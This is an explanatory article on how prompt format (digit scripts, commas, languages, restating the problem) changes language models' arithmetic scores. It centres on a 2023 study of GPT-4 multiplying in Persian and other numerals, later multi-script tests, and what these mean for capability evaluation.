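# Language-model abilities that appear only under unusual prompt formats, and how evaluators should search for them

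## What it means for a prompt format to hide an ability

Evaluators usually write each task once, in the obvious way, and treat the score as a measure of what the model can do. But the score can change a good deal when the same task is written in different numerals, another notation or another language. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) gave the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 sums such as 8302080 + 3529456, and it got 84.4% of them right. When they added commas, as in 8,302,080 + 3,529,456, it got 98.9% right. An evaluator who tested only plain digits would have underestimated how well the model could add.

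The prompt format is the way a tester writes a task down (script, language, notation, layout, division into messages), as distinct from the task itself. The default format is the one an evaluator would use without special thought, usually English text with the Hindu-Arabic digits 0 to 9. Some sources call these digits "Arabic numerals", but Persian and Arabic texts often use a different set, the Perso-Arabic digits. Whether a poor score in the default format conceals an ability depends on how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

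### From a prompt to an answer

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which the model reads and writes as single units. Tokens are often parts of words or groups of up to three digits. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the sentence "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". OpenAI estimates that the average English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and warns that "red", "Red" and "red" with a leading space may all be tokenized differently.

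The tokenizer splits numbers too, which helps explain the effect of the commas. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, while the eight-digit answer, 11831536, becomes 118, 315 and 36. The chunks of the answer don't line up with the chunks of the input numbers. Commas force the tokenizer to split every three digits from the right instead, so the chunks line up.

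Other models split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, whereas OpenAI's latest open models and Meta's newer Llama models have a token for every number of one to three digits. A format that moves the token boundaries in one model may therefore not move them in another. Unfamiliar digits also tend to break into more tokens than familiar ones, and Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found that accuracy falls as the number of tokens per digit rises. This is one reason to expect unusual formats to hurt performance more often than they help.

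The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. *Language and capabilities testing LLM mathematical abilities* describes experiments on GPT-4's multiplication in 2023. For 23*78, GPT-4 had learned to write "179", then "4", then stop, giving the correct answer, 1794. For 723*878, it wrote 634014 instead of 634794, so the first token, 634, was right and the second was wrong. If GPT-4 did anything like long multiplication, the output didn't show it.

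A setting called temperature controls how the software picks the next token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give much the same answer. At temperature 1 it draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so a model whose probability is spread over several answers may give a wrong answer on one run and the right answer on the next.

The effect of format also depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so whether it answers a question correctly depends partly on what sort of document the question seems to belong to. When asked "Could ya tell me what 23*78 is?", the GPT-4 base model sometimes continued with an invented conversation that contained no answer. It did better when the question began by addressing a computer. A chat model has had further training to answer a user in conversation, and its prompts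 contain markers that separate the user's messages from its own. This training makes a model much less sensitive to wording, but it does not remove the dependence on format, since the GPT-4 that had trouble with plain digits was a chat model.

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do very little before giving an immediate answer. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next, which turns a hard problem into a series of easier ones. GPT-4 multiplied 723 by 878 correctly when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Many newer models reason this way by default, and the user may not see the reasoning.

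### Elicitation

Step-by-step prompting is one example of elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities after training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other methods, including better prompts, tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on examples of a task, can serve the same purpose. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

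In a deployed product, software that the user never sees may well set the prompt format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness, meaning the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers and calls its tools. The format it uses may differ from the one an evaluator would have chosen.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what better elicitation would have shown. Readers of published evaluations often cannot judge how large the gap might be. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles they audited on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

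### The format gap

Rewriting the task is about the cheapest elicitation there is, since it needs no tools and no training. To measure what it brings, take a set F of formats that all preserve the meaning of the task, including the default format f₀. Let A(f) be the model's accuracy on a fixed set of test items written in format f, with the temperature and everything else held constant. Then:

format gap = max { A(f) : f in F } − A(f₀)

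Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 200 multiplication problems with five-digit numbers in four formats. The model gets 124 right (62%) in the default format, plain Hindu-Arabic digits, 142 (71%) with commas, 116 (58%) with the numbers spelled out in English, and 90 (45%) in Persian digits. The format gap is 71 − 62 = 9 percentage points. The two formats that lowered accuracy do not reduce the gap. The gap cannot be negative because F includes the default, and a gap of zero means that no format in F beat the default. If the evaluator had not tried commas, the gap would have been zero.

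So the result depends on which formats go into the set, and also on chance. Every score A(f) from a finite test contains some noise, so the highest of several scores tends to overstate how well its format works. Evaluators usually guard against this by choosing the format on one part of the items and taking the final score from held-out items.

The formula compares whole formats, rather than counting a problem as solved if the model got it right in any of the four. Counting that way would give the model four tries at every problem, so the total could easily be well above 71%, and the gain would not be due to format alone.

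As a working rule, a new format preserves the meaning of an item if a person or a simple program could convert the item from the default format to the new one and back without knowing how to solve it. Commas and Persian digits meet this rule, but a worked example, a hint about the method, or an instruction to split the problem into parts does not.

Some researchers would object to taking the maximum. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present only if the model's average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. Under this definition, an ability is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. An ability that appeared only in one odd script would probably count as latent. The average is the sensible measure for anyone who wants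 to rely on a model in ordinary use, but the maximum is necessary for determining what a model could be made to do.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

People use the word for at least three different situations, and a higher score in a new format can come from any of them.

In the simplest case, the default format fails to trigger an ability that another format triggers. For example, GPT-4 adds more accurately when the numbers are written with commas. The commas mark where the thousands begin, but that can be worked out from the plain digits, and they give no information about how to add. They also lengthen the text, which gives the model slightly more computation. Singh and Strouse tested whether this explained the improvement by padding the plain sums with extra spaces, and the padding did not produce it.

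Worked examples in a prompt supply information, and room for a chain of thought supplies computation. A model that solves a problem after reading three similar solutions has shown that it can follow examples, which is useful, but not that it can solve the problem unaided. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) treats a complete rule, a set of examples and a chance to investigate as separate input conditions. A model that succeeds under one may not succeed under another, even if an ideal observer could extract the same information from all of them.

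It is not always easy to tell whether examples have taught a model something or only clarified the task. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model may fail a prompted question because it cannot access information that its probabilities do contain, and that examples or a reasoning trace may fix this. Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before any training. They propose distinguishing the two by measuring how much information the training had to add to the model.

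A format can also help indirectly, by changing what the model writes before it answers. GPT-4 did better at multiplication when the numbers were in Persian digits, but the main reason seems to be that those prompts more often led it to restate the question first. The Persian prompt still preserves the meaning and belongs in F. A positive format gap is therefore not enough to show that the default format was hiding an ability in the plain sense, and evaluators have to read the outputs as well as the scores.

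More attempts can also produce a correct answer. In the GPT-4 multiplication experiments, the model solved 63% of 400 problems in one run at temperature 1, and 73% at least once in three runs. If it had had the same 63% chance of solving every problem on each run, it would have solved about 95% at least once. The much smaller increase suggests that GPT-4 got most problems either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, and that its results varied by chance on a modest number of others. For those problems, a change of format, like a second run, can turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

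Only the untriggered ability is hidden by format in the strict sense. The task, the information, the room to reason and the number of attempts all stay the same, so only the format can explain the difference. Evaluators should not ignore the other two kinds, though, because after release users can paste in examples, let the model reason at length and ask it the same thing fifty times. Repeated attempts are especially useful when a right answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that either runs or does not, and much less useful when nobody can tell which of the fifty answers is right.

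### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

A model can do something if at least one prompt gets it to, so a failed prompt doesn't rule out an ability, and a single success is enough to establish it. The writer Gwern made this point about OpenAI's GPT-3 in *GPT 3* (2020), and argued that many of the model's supposed failures were the fault of the person writing the prompt.

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is evidence that it lacks it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability. A model with the ability would pass in the default format 70% of the time, and a model without it would never pass. A pass would then prove that the model has the ability, but a failure would only lower the probability from 50% to about 23%. A failure in a second format with the same pass rate,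 if it were independent of the first, would lower it to about 8%. In practice, a model often fails in two formats for the same reason, so the second failure would lower the probability by less.

Passes can mislead too. The answer may have been in the training data, the scorer may have made a mistake, and blind guessing gets a quarter of the items right on a multiple-choice test with four options. Still, a pass is stronger evidence of an ability than a failure is of its absence, and the difference is greatest for answers that can't plausibly be guessed, such as a six-digit product.

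When a test is for a dangerous ability, people usually want to rely on a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the ability. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. They add that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

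## GPT-4 multiplying better when the numbers were written in Persian digits

The Persian-digit effect comes from one study, *Language and Capabilities*, which is also the source of the GPT-4 multiplication examples above. Its author did the work under Nicholas Kees Dupuis as a scholar in the summer 2023 round of MATS, a research and mentoring programme for people entering AI safety. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, the research phase ran from 10 July to 1 September.

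The result is now out of date as evidence about current models. GPT-4 was the most advanced model available to the public when the project began. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, including one of two nine-digit numbers. Those models may well have reasoned before answering, which GPT-4 did not do in these experiments. The study is still worth examining in detail because the author kept looking for the cause after finding the effect, and the obvious explanation turned out to be wrong.

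### The set-up and the surprise

A person who has never seen the Devanagari digits used in Nepal can still work out २३*७८ with a chart of the ten symbols. They can convert the problem to familiar digits, multiply, and convert the answer back, all in their head. The author doubted that GPT-4 could do the same. It might manage each step when it wrote them out, but be unable to chain them together before writing the first token of an answer.

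Each prompt to GPT-4 was a multiplication problem without words, such as "373x323" or "۳۷۳*۳۲۳". The problems were written in nine numeral systems: Hindu-Arabic, Persian, Devanagari, Bengali, Burmese, Thai, Roman, ordinary Chinese, and the more elaborate Chinese characters used in financial documents. They also used three multiplication signs (*, x and ⋅), in case the sign itself had cultural associations. The temperature was 0, and the only other text was the standard opening instruction, "You are a helpful assistant."

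The MATS study was about what GPT-4 could do without step-by-step working, and none of the prompts asked for it. Such working would have made the task much easier. *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), a demonstration from the same August, shows a user getting GPT-4 to split 423 into 400 + 20 + 3 and 567 into 500 + 60 + 7 and multiply the parts.

The scoring was generous. A program marked a reply correct if it contained the right product in any numeral system, with or without commas, even when GPT-4 had ignored other instructions.

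Before the main test, the author checked that GPT-4 could read the numerals. It solved every one-digit and two-digit problem except a few scattered products of two-digit numbers, so it could evidently read the symbols and recognize the task as multiplication. The author then ran 168 three-digit problems in each numeral system. With that many problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the test could detect large differences between systems but not small ones.

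The author expected accuracy to follow the amount of training text in each numeral system. Hindu-Arabic digits would do best, Chinese and Roman numerals reasonably well, Devanagari and Bengali a little worse, Persian worse still, and Burmese and Thai worst.

GPT-4 multiplied better with Persian digits or Roman numerals than with Hindu-Arabic digits. It also did much better with formal Chinese numerals than with ordinary ones, although the ordinary ones are far more common in everyday text.

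### What GPT-4 wrote before the answer

GPT-4 multiplied better with Persian digits because of how it worded its replies. When the problem was in Persian digits, it usually answered with an English sentence that used Hindu-Arabic digits, such as "The product of 373 and 323 is", followed by the answer. When the problem was in Hindu-Arabic digits, its replies varied more, and it often gave just a number.

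GPT-4 multiplied correctly more often when its reply restated the problem than when it gave only an answer. Prompts with Persian digits did better because they more often led it to restate the problem. Among replies that restated the problem, Persian digits had no advantage.

The other numeral systems had habits of their own:

| Numerals in the prompt | What GPT-4 tended to write |
|---|---|
| Hindu-Arabic | Often the answer alone |
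| Persian | An English sentence restating the problem in Hindu-Arabic digits |
| Roman | An English sentence with each number repeated in Hindu-Arabic digits in brackets |
| Formal Chinese | A Chinese sentence, almost always with each number repeated in Hindu-Arabic digits |
| Ordinary Chinese | A Chinese sentence without that repetition |
| Bengali | A sentence mostly in Bengali words and digits, with more wrong answers |
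| Burmese and Thai | A mixture of all of these, plus long apologies for being unable to read the numerals |

This also explains the gap between the two kinds of Chinese numerals. When asked for 767 × 878 in formal characters, GPT-4 rewrote both numbers in Hindu-Arabic digits and gave the right answer, 673,426. With ordinary characters, it skipped that step and gave 672,666. GPT-4's apologies for being unable to read Burmese and Thai numerals were mistaken, since it answered other problems in them correctly. An evaluator who relied on those apologies would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 couldn't read those numerals.

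GPT-4 restated the problem at a different rate with each of the three multiplication signs. With Roman numerals, "x" caused failures because GPT-4 read it as the numeral ten and replied that the whole string was not a valid number.

Sorting replies after the fact gives weaker evidence than an experiment. The author had not chosen which problems GPT-4 restated, and if it restated easier ones more often, restating would look helpful even if it wasn't. Some of the sorted groups were also very small, including the one for Hindu-Arabic digits. The author needed a prompt that would make GPT-4 restate the problem every time.

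It was also unclear where the habit came from. The author thought it would be striking if training GPT-4 to be a good assistant had led it to add text that raised its own accuracy. The author repeated some of the tests on the GPT-4 base model, which had not had that training. Most of its output was gibberish that repeated the same numbers, but it occasionally converted a problem from another numeral system into Hindu-Arabic digits, not always accurately. The author concluded that the tendency already existed in the base model and that later training had greatly strengthened it. That seems plausible, but a few conversions among mostly gibberish can't settle it.

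### Ten prompt languages and six numeral systems

For the controlled test, the author gave GPT-4 the example sentence "The product of 2 and 3 is 6" and then asked for the product of two new numbers. The author wrote this instruction in ten languages and combined each with six numeral systems, leaving out Roman numerals and both kinds of Chinese numerals. The 60 combinations included English instructions with Thai numerals and Farsi instructions with Bengali numerals.

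In a trial run, many replies to the Chinese prompt discussed the translation of "product" in the sense of something sold in a shop, instead of doing the arithmetic. Native speakers suggested another phrase, which the author used as the basis for some of the other languages, including Burmese. For others, the author used automatic translation, often by GPT-4 itself. The ten prompts all meant "find the product", but they weren't exact translations of one another, so a low score in one language could have come from the prompt's wording.

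This time Hindu-Arabic digits clearly did best, whatever language the instructions were in. Matching the language to the numerals didn't clearly help. Bengali digits did no better with Bengali instructions, and neither did Persian digits with Farsi instructions. But a few of the least natural combinations in the test did surprisingly well, such as Devanagari digits with Farsi instructions, and Persian or Bengali digits with Thai instructions.

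The author again read the replies and found that, in the odd pairs that did well, GPT-4 had often ignored the instruction to answer in the prompt's numerals and used Hindu-Arabic digits instead. Its accuracy was lower when it followed every instruction. The author guessed that GPT-4, faced with several unfamiliar demands at once, had dropped one that happened to make the arithmetic harder.

These replies counted as successes only because the scoring accepted any correct product, whichever numerals it was written in. A stricter scorer that accepted only the numerals of the prompt would have marked the same replies wrong, and those pairs would have looked like the worst in the test. Both rules are reasonable, but the stricter one measures whether GPT-4 can follow the formatting instruction as well as multiply.

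The author then split the replies by the digits they used. Among those that used Hindu-Arabic digits for both the numbers and the answer, accuracy was about 35% for nearly every combination, and the exceptions had very few replies. The language of the instructions hardly mattered. Among the replies that kept the prompt's numerals, the ranking was much closer to the original prediction. Hindu-Arabic digits did best, Bengali, Devanagari and Persian did worse but adequately, and Burmese and Thai did very badly.

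So the advantage that Persian digits had in the first test disappeared. An evaluator in 2023 could have gotten the same benefit by writing the problem in ordinary digits and asking for a one-sentence answer, an instruction that gives no hint about how to multiply. Telling GPT-4 to reply with only the number, which makes scoring easier, would have removed that benefit.

GPT-4's tokenizer made a three-digit number one token in Hindu-Arabic digits and six tokens in each of the other five systems. This may partly explain why Hindu-Arabic digits did best, but it can't explain the ranking among the other five, such as why Devanagari beat Burmese. The author's hunch was that GPT-4 had seen more arithmetic in some numerals than in others.

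### Where the Hindu-Arabic digits had to be

When GPT-4 restates a multiplication problem in its reply, the digits it uses for the restated numbers and for the answer might each affect its accuracy. To test these effects separately, the author wrote all the problems in Bengali digits, which GPT-4 could read well enough but multiplied less accurately. The instructions told GPT-4 to restate the numbers in either Bengali or Hindu-Arabic digits, and to give the answer in either one, making four versions.

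The script of the answer mattered a lot, far more than the script of the restated numbers. Restating the numbers in Hindu-Arabic digits could even lower accuracy, apparently when the answer still had to be in Bengali. The author speculated that GPT-4 was using the Bengali digits in its restatement as a reference for writing the answer, even though it handled those digits well in other contexts. Nearly all the Hindu-Arabic answers also took only two tokens, while answers in other numerals often took 12 or 15, which leaves more places to make a mistake.

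The next experiment tested whether order mattered. GPT-4 had to write each answer in both Hindu-Arabic digits and the other numerals, and its answers were more accurate when the Hindu-Arabic version came first. It seems that GPT-4 could convert a finished answer from one script to another, but could not do the whole calculation in familiar digits before writing anything and then write only the converted result. A person could write the two versions in either order. This is the study's best evidence for the author's original suspicion that GPT-4 couldn't silently chain the steps together.

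GPT-4 often put a Hindu-Arabic version in brackets after an unfamiliar numeral, presumably because training had rewarded it for being easy to read. The author thought that this habit now also raised accuracy in some contexts. Anyone reading the transcript would have had little reason to notice, because the brackets seemed to be there only to help the reader.

### The prompt, the reply and the boundary between them

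It is not obvious why writing the numbers a second time should help GPT-4, since they were already in the prompt and the model predicts each new token from all the text so far.

One comparison used three prompts, all in Hindu-Arabic digits. The first ended with the equation "x*y=", and GPT-4 had only to give the answer. With the second, GPT-4 wrote the equation itself before the answer. With the third, it wrote the two numbers and the answer separated by dots, without mathematical symbols. GPT-4 did best when it wrote the equation itself, slightly worse with the dots, and worst when the equation was only in the prompt. The differences were small but consistent.

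The equation came right before the answer in the first two versions, which differed mainly in the marker that separates the user's message from the model's reply. The author suggested that training had affected how much weight the model gives to text on either side of that marker. A smaller test on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI instruction-following model that doesn't use a chat format, showed much the same pattern, so the effect wasn't confined to chat models.

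Apparently, not just any extra text before the answer helps. GPT-4 did significantly worse when told to put the numbers and the answer into a string of unrelated words, following the example "tree ocean sky fire 2 germany 3 toolshed 6", than when it gave the answer alone. An invented language, in which "Blin frecknen yan 2 vil 3 bol 6" supposedly meant "The product of 2 and 3 is 6", produced worse results than the real languages. If the benefit came only from the extra computation that comes with extra tokens, the random words should have helped too. But arranging random words is itself a task, and it may have hurt performance more than the extra computation helped, so the test doesn't completely rule out the computation explanation.

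In six versions of another test, GPT-4 had to recite "The Star-Spangled Banner" with the two numbers and the answer at different points between the stanzas. It multiplied equally well in all six.

### The fourth and fifth digits

When GPT-4 got a product wrong, it usually got most of the digits right. The great majority of its wrong answers in Hindu-Arabic digits had mistakes in the fourth digit, the fifth digit or both. The first three were rarely wrong, and the sixth almost never. In a typical error, GPT-4 gave 634,014 for 723 × 878 instead of 634,794. Another typical error came on a Roman numeral problem, where it gave 327,394 for 373 × 878 instead of 327,494, with only the fourth digit wrong.

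Ordinary long multiplication shows why these digits are hard. If the two numbers have the digits a, b, c and d, e, f, then:

(100a + 10b + c) × (100d + 10e + f) = 10000ad + 1000(ae + bd) + 100(af + be + cd) + 10(bf + ce) + cf

The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For 723 × 878, 3 × 8 = 24, so the answer ends in 4, with 2 to carry. The fifth digit comes from two products plus the carry, 2 × 8 + 3 × 7 + 2 = 39, so it is 9, with 3 to carry. The fourth comes from three products plus the new carry, 7 × 8 + 2 × 7 + 3 × 8 + 3 = 97, so it is 7. GPT-4 got both of these digits wrong, writing 0 instead of 7 and 1 instead of 9.

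The first three digits also depend on carries, but a good estimate of the product will usually produce them. The last digit can be found by multiplying only the last digits of the two numbers. Only the middle digits require the model to keep several partial products and add them up. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* identifies carrying digits and holding on to partial products as what makes multiplying larger numbers demanding.

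The author preferred a token-based explanation. A six-digit answer in Hindu-Arabic digits is two tokens of three digits each, and GPT-4 tended to get the first token right and the second nearly right. In the base model, too, the most probable first tokens were often numerically close to the correct one. But the same digits were also the least accurate in the other numeral systems, where the answers had many more tokens. That fits the arithmetic explanation better, although the two are compatible, and the near-miss tokens are much what one would expect from a model that estimates.

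### The "Croatian" lead

Oddly, in the test of 60 combinations, Croatian instructions did a little better than those in any other language when the numbers were in Hindu-Arabic digits. If the difference was real, some languages might be better than others for mathematics, perhaps because of who wrote the training text.

The author followed up with a much larger set of new problems, testing each with prompts in Croatian, Bosnian, Polish, Russian and Serbian (in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets) and with four slightly different English wordings. The Croatian advantage disappeared, and the author attributed the original result to a small sample.

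A native speaker of Serbian then checked the prompts and found that the "Croatian" one began in Croatian ("Odgovorite u sljedećem formatu", or "Answer in the following format") but continued in Polish, because the author had pasted in the wrong text and mislabelled it. GPT-4 had done just as well with this mixture as with the correct prompts. The mistake did no damage here, but if the advantage had held up, the author might have attributed the effect of a garbled prompt to Croatian, and nobody could have detected the error from the scores alone.

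The follow-up also compares which problems the model solved with each prompt language. For five of the six Slavic prompts, 83% to 85% of the correct answers were on problems the model solved with all six, and well under 1% were on problems it solved with no other Slavic prompt. For Russian, the figures were 92.6% and 2.9%. Because the set of problems solved with all six prompts is the same for each language, these percentages imply that the Russian prompt produced about a tenth fewer correct answers than the Polish one. The author describes this drop as very small, but it is larger than that suggests. With the Russian prompt, the model also solved more problems that it missed with all the others, so language may have a slight effect on particular problems.

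The four English wordings differed from one another in much the same way, so changing the language had little more effect than rewording the English prompt. For each wording, between 90% and 92% of the correct answers were on problems the model solved with all four. For one wording, 4.5% were on problems it solved with none of the other three.

Changing the problems affected accuracy far more. Accuracy was about 35% in the earlier test and about 63% in the later ones, even though some of the prompts were the same. Because the problems differed, the two figures can't sensibly be compared. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which independently tested GPT-4 on random three-digit numbers, reported 46% accuracy with ordinary digits. Accuracy was 39% with the numbers in lower-case words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"), but only the last was significantly worse than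 with digits.

### Three runs at the same problems

By this point the author suspected that some of the variation between prompts was random. To check, the author ran the same 400 problems three times at temperature 1 instead of 0, using the English instruction to answer with "The product of 2 and 3 is 6". As reported earlier, GPT-4 solved 63% of the problems in one run, about the same as at temperature 0, and 73% in at least one of the three runs.

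A gain of 10 percentage points from doing nothing but asking again is a warning to anyone comparing formats. The author remarked that running the same prompt several times might be just as effective as changing the language. But the total is also well short of the 95% or so that GPT-4 would have reached if every failure were bad luck. That figure assumes a 63% chance on every problem in every run, with the runs independent, so that the chance of failing all three times is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%:

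1 − (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.95

If GPT-4's three attempts at each problem had been independent, it would have solved about 380 of the 400 problems at least once, but it solved only 292. Of the 148 problems it failed on the first run, it solved 40, or 27%, in two more attempts, while independent attempts would have solved 86%.

The failures therefore clustered on particular problems. Two percentages aren't enough to show exactly how, but they would fit a simple pattern in which GPT-4 was always right on about half the problems, never right on just under a quarter, and right half the time on the rest. The real pattern was no doubt messier. The answers from the language tests also support clustering. On problems where the languages disagreed, GPT-4 often gave the same one to three wrong answers in several of them, so it was choosing among a few candidates rather than guessing at random.

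A format that made GPT-4 solve many problems it otherwise never solved would be much better evidence of a hidden ability than one that only changed results in the unstable group. The restatement effect is supported by more than a few lucky items, since it appeared across several numeral systems and again when the author controlled the replies directly, while the "Croatian" effect had no such support. A later section covers the statistics evaluators can use to tell such cases apart.

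### What the author made of it

The author considered GPT-4's ability to do mathematics "not very important", and its ability to do it without chain of thought even less so. Hindu-Arabic digits unsurprisingly gave the best results once the replies were comparable, and later tests of numeral scripts have mostly found the same. The author was more interested that GPT-4 could get more answers right with a method it did not use by default. Unfamiliar numerals triggered that method more or less by accident.

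The same thing might happen in a domain where it matters. Nearly all the mathematics in the training data uses Hindu-Arabic digits, but people might mostly write about some specialised tasks in Bengali or Chinese numerals, or in a language that evaluators seldom try. The author thought that testing this "cultural palette" more thoroughly might be important for monitoring what models can do, but guessed that the examples that matter are "very few, possibly none at all".

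## Digit scripts, separators and token boundaries in later tests of arithmetic

The Persian-digit study covered one model, one operation and nine numeral systems. Reddy and colleagues ran a broader test on newer models, with 336 arithmetic expressions in 21 digit scripts and six styles of punctuation. Unfamiliar digits made the models much worse at arithmetic. Researchers working on tokenization had meanwhile nearly doubled a small model's accuracy on sums by moving the token boundaries without changing the text.

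### Arithmetic in 21 digit scripts

Reddy and colleagues started with 500 expressions, 125 for each of the four basic operations. They dropped 109 because the numbers were so large that every model failed in a preliminary check, and another 55 because they could not assign them consistently to the punctuation styles. The remaining 336 contain whole numbers and decimals of one to eight digits. The team rewrote each expression in 20 other scripts, from widely used scripts such as Devanagari, Bengali and Thai to Adlam and Osmanya, which hardly appear in training data. Many of these scripts have no standard signs for the operations, so the expressions used words such as "plus" and "divided by". With Hindu-Arabic digits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same with words as with signs, so the words probably did little to lower scores.

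The test covered four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) and five small open-weight models. Most of the small models could not read the digits, so the main analysis deals with the large ones. None of those four is a leading model any more.

The large models could read most of the scripts. When prompted to convert 30 numbers from each script into Hindu-Arabic digits, three of them got around 90% right and Llama around 80%. Most failures came from a few scripts. Claude converted every number in 18 of the 20 scripts but almost none in Osmanya, a script for writing Somali. Several models mistook Osmanya for Osage, an unrelated script from North America. Llama recognized Adlam and Burmese digits every time but converted none of the numbers written in them.

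Accuracy on arithmetic fell by about 66 to 87% on average when the problems were written in another script instead of Hindu-Arabic digits. The models could evidently read most of the unfamiliar digits, and they could solve the same problems in Hindu-Arabic digits, but they usually failed when they had to read the unfamiliar digits and calculate at the same time. GPT-4 had the same trouble in 2023.

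Part of the drop may come from writing the answer in the required script rather than from the calculation. Every version of the script prompt asked for the answer alone, in the same script as the question. Scoring required an exact match, so a correct result in Hindu-Arabic digits would apparently have counted as wrong. GPT-4 had been considerably less accurate when it had to answer in Bengali digits. Repeating the newer test but accepting answers in any digits, as the 2023 scoring did, would show how much of the loss comes from writing the answer, but the published results for scripts do not include such a version.

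Reddy and colleagues also tried several ways to help the models. Naming the script made no noticeable difference. Writing the operation in a language that uses the script, such as Hindi for Devanagari, helped considerably, although matching the language to the numerals had not clearly helped GPT-4. A table matching each digit to its Hindu-Arabic equivalent helped most. The table adds information as well as changing the format, but the models had already shown that they could give most of these equivalents. It probably made the equivalents easier to use during a calculation.

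### What the regression adds

Accuracy depends on the operation, the length of the numbers, the model and the prompt as well as the script. To separate these factors, Reddy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a right answer. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so 80% accuracy means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Each factor has a coefficient c and multiplies the odds by e^c.

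The coefficient for Devanagari is −1.995, compared with Hindu-Arabic digits. The coefficient for the prompt with the digit table is +0.581, compared with the basic English prompt. For a set of problems on which a model scores 80% in Hindu-Arabic digits:

odds in Devanagari = 4 × e^(−1.995) ≈ 0.54, or about 35% accuracy

odds with the digit table = 0.54 × e^(0.581) ≈ 0.97, or about 49% accuracy

The prompt with the table recovers 14 of the 45 percentage points lost. Part of that gain comes from the question, which is also in the matching language in this prompt. Matching the language alone has a coefficient of +0.238. The table accounts for the remaining 0.343, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

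All 15 scripts in the regression have negative coefficients. The same 80% would fall to about 52% in Perso-Arabic digits, the mildest case, and to about 10% in Chinese numerals, the worst. But the Chinese numerals changed the notation as well as the symbols. The number 3,826,995 appeared as 三百八十二万六千九百九十五, which spells out the hundreds, thousands and ten-thousands. Reddy and colleagues left out five scripts, including Adlam and Osmanya, because the models often got nothing right in them, so the real range of losses is wider than these figures suggest.

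The amount of training text explains some of this ranking. In samples from four large training collections, Perso-Arabic digits made up about 12% of all digits and Devanagari about 9%, and these two scripts had the smallest penalties. The less common scripts don't follow this pattern. Kannada digits made up only 0.2% but had almost the same penalty as Devanagari, while Bengali digits were seven times as common as Kannada and had a slightly larger penalty.

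The regression also includes the number of tokens per digit, with a coefficient of −0.198. The 35% figure for Devanagari holds only if this number stays the same when the script changes, and it often doesn't. With GPT-4's tokenizer, it rose from one-third to two. An increase that large would lower the odds of a correct answer by another 28%, reducing accuracy from 35% to about 28%.

These figures suggest that the extra tokens hurt performance much less than the unfamiliar script does. This estimate is not very reliable, because within any one model the script largely determines how many tokens each digit takes. The regression therefore has to separate the two effects mostly by comparing models, and only three models were left in it.

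### Gemini's unexplained low scores

Reddy and colleagues excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro from the script regression because it scored so low on arithmetic in other scripts, where it was the worst of the four models. They do not explain the low scores. Poor reading is an unlikely cause, since Gemini converted digits about as well as GPT-4o and was the only one of the four that could reliably read Osmanya.

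The test settings might account for it. According to Google's developer page *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons before it answers. Developers can set the reasoning budget between 128 and 32,768 tokens, but they can't switch reasoning off. If the limit on total output is too low, the reasoning can use it all up. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a discussion on Google's developer forum about models returning no text, one reply points out that a limit of 100 tokens leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro none for the answer. A high limit doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad posted the record of a request in which the same model used 65,535 tokens for reasoning and returned no answer.

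A tight output limit would fit the pattern of Gemini's scores. Gemini would usually finish converting a number within the limit because the task takes little reasoning, but multiplying two long numbers in Tamil digits could take much more. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 don't do hidden reasoning, so the same limit would hardly affect them. Reddy and colleagues report that some models used up their output limit before answering. They give the temperatures (0.7 for the scripts and 0.3 for the punctuation styles) but not the output limit or Gemini's reasoning budget.

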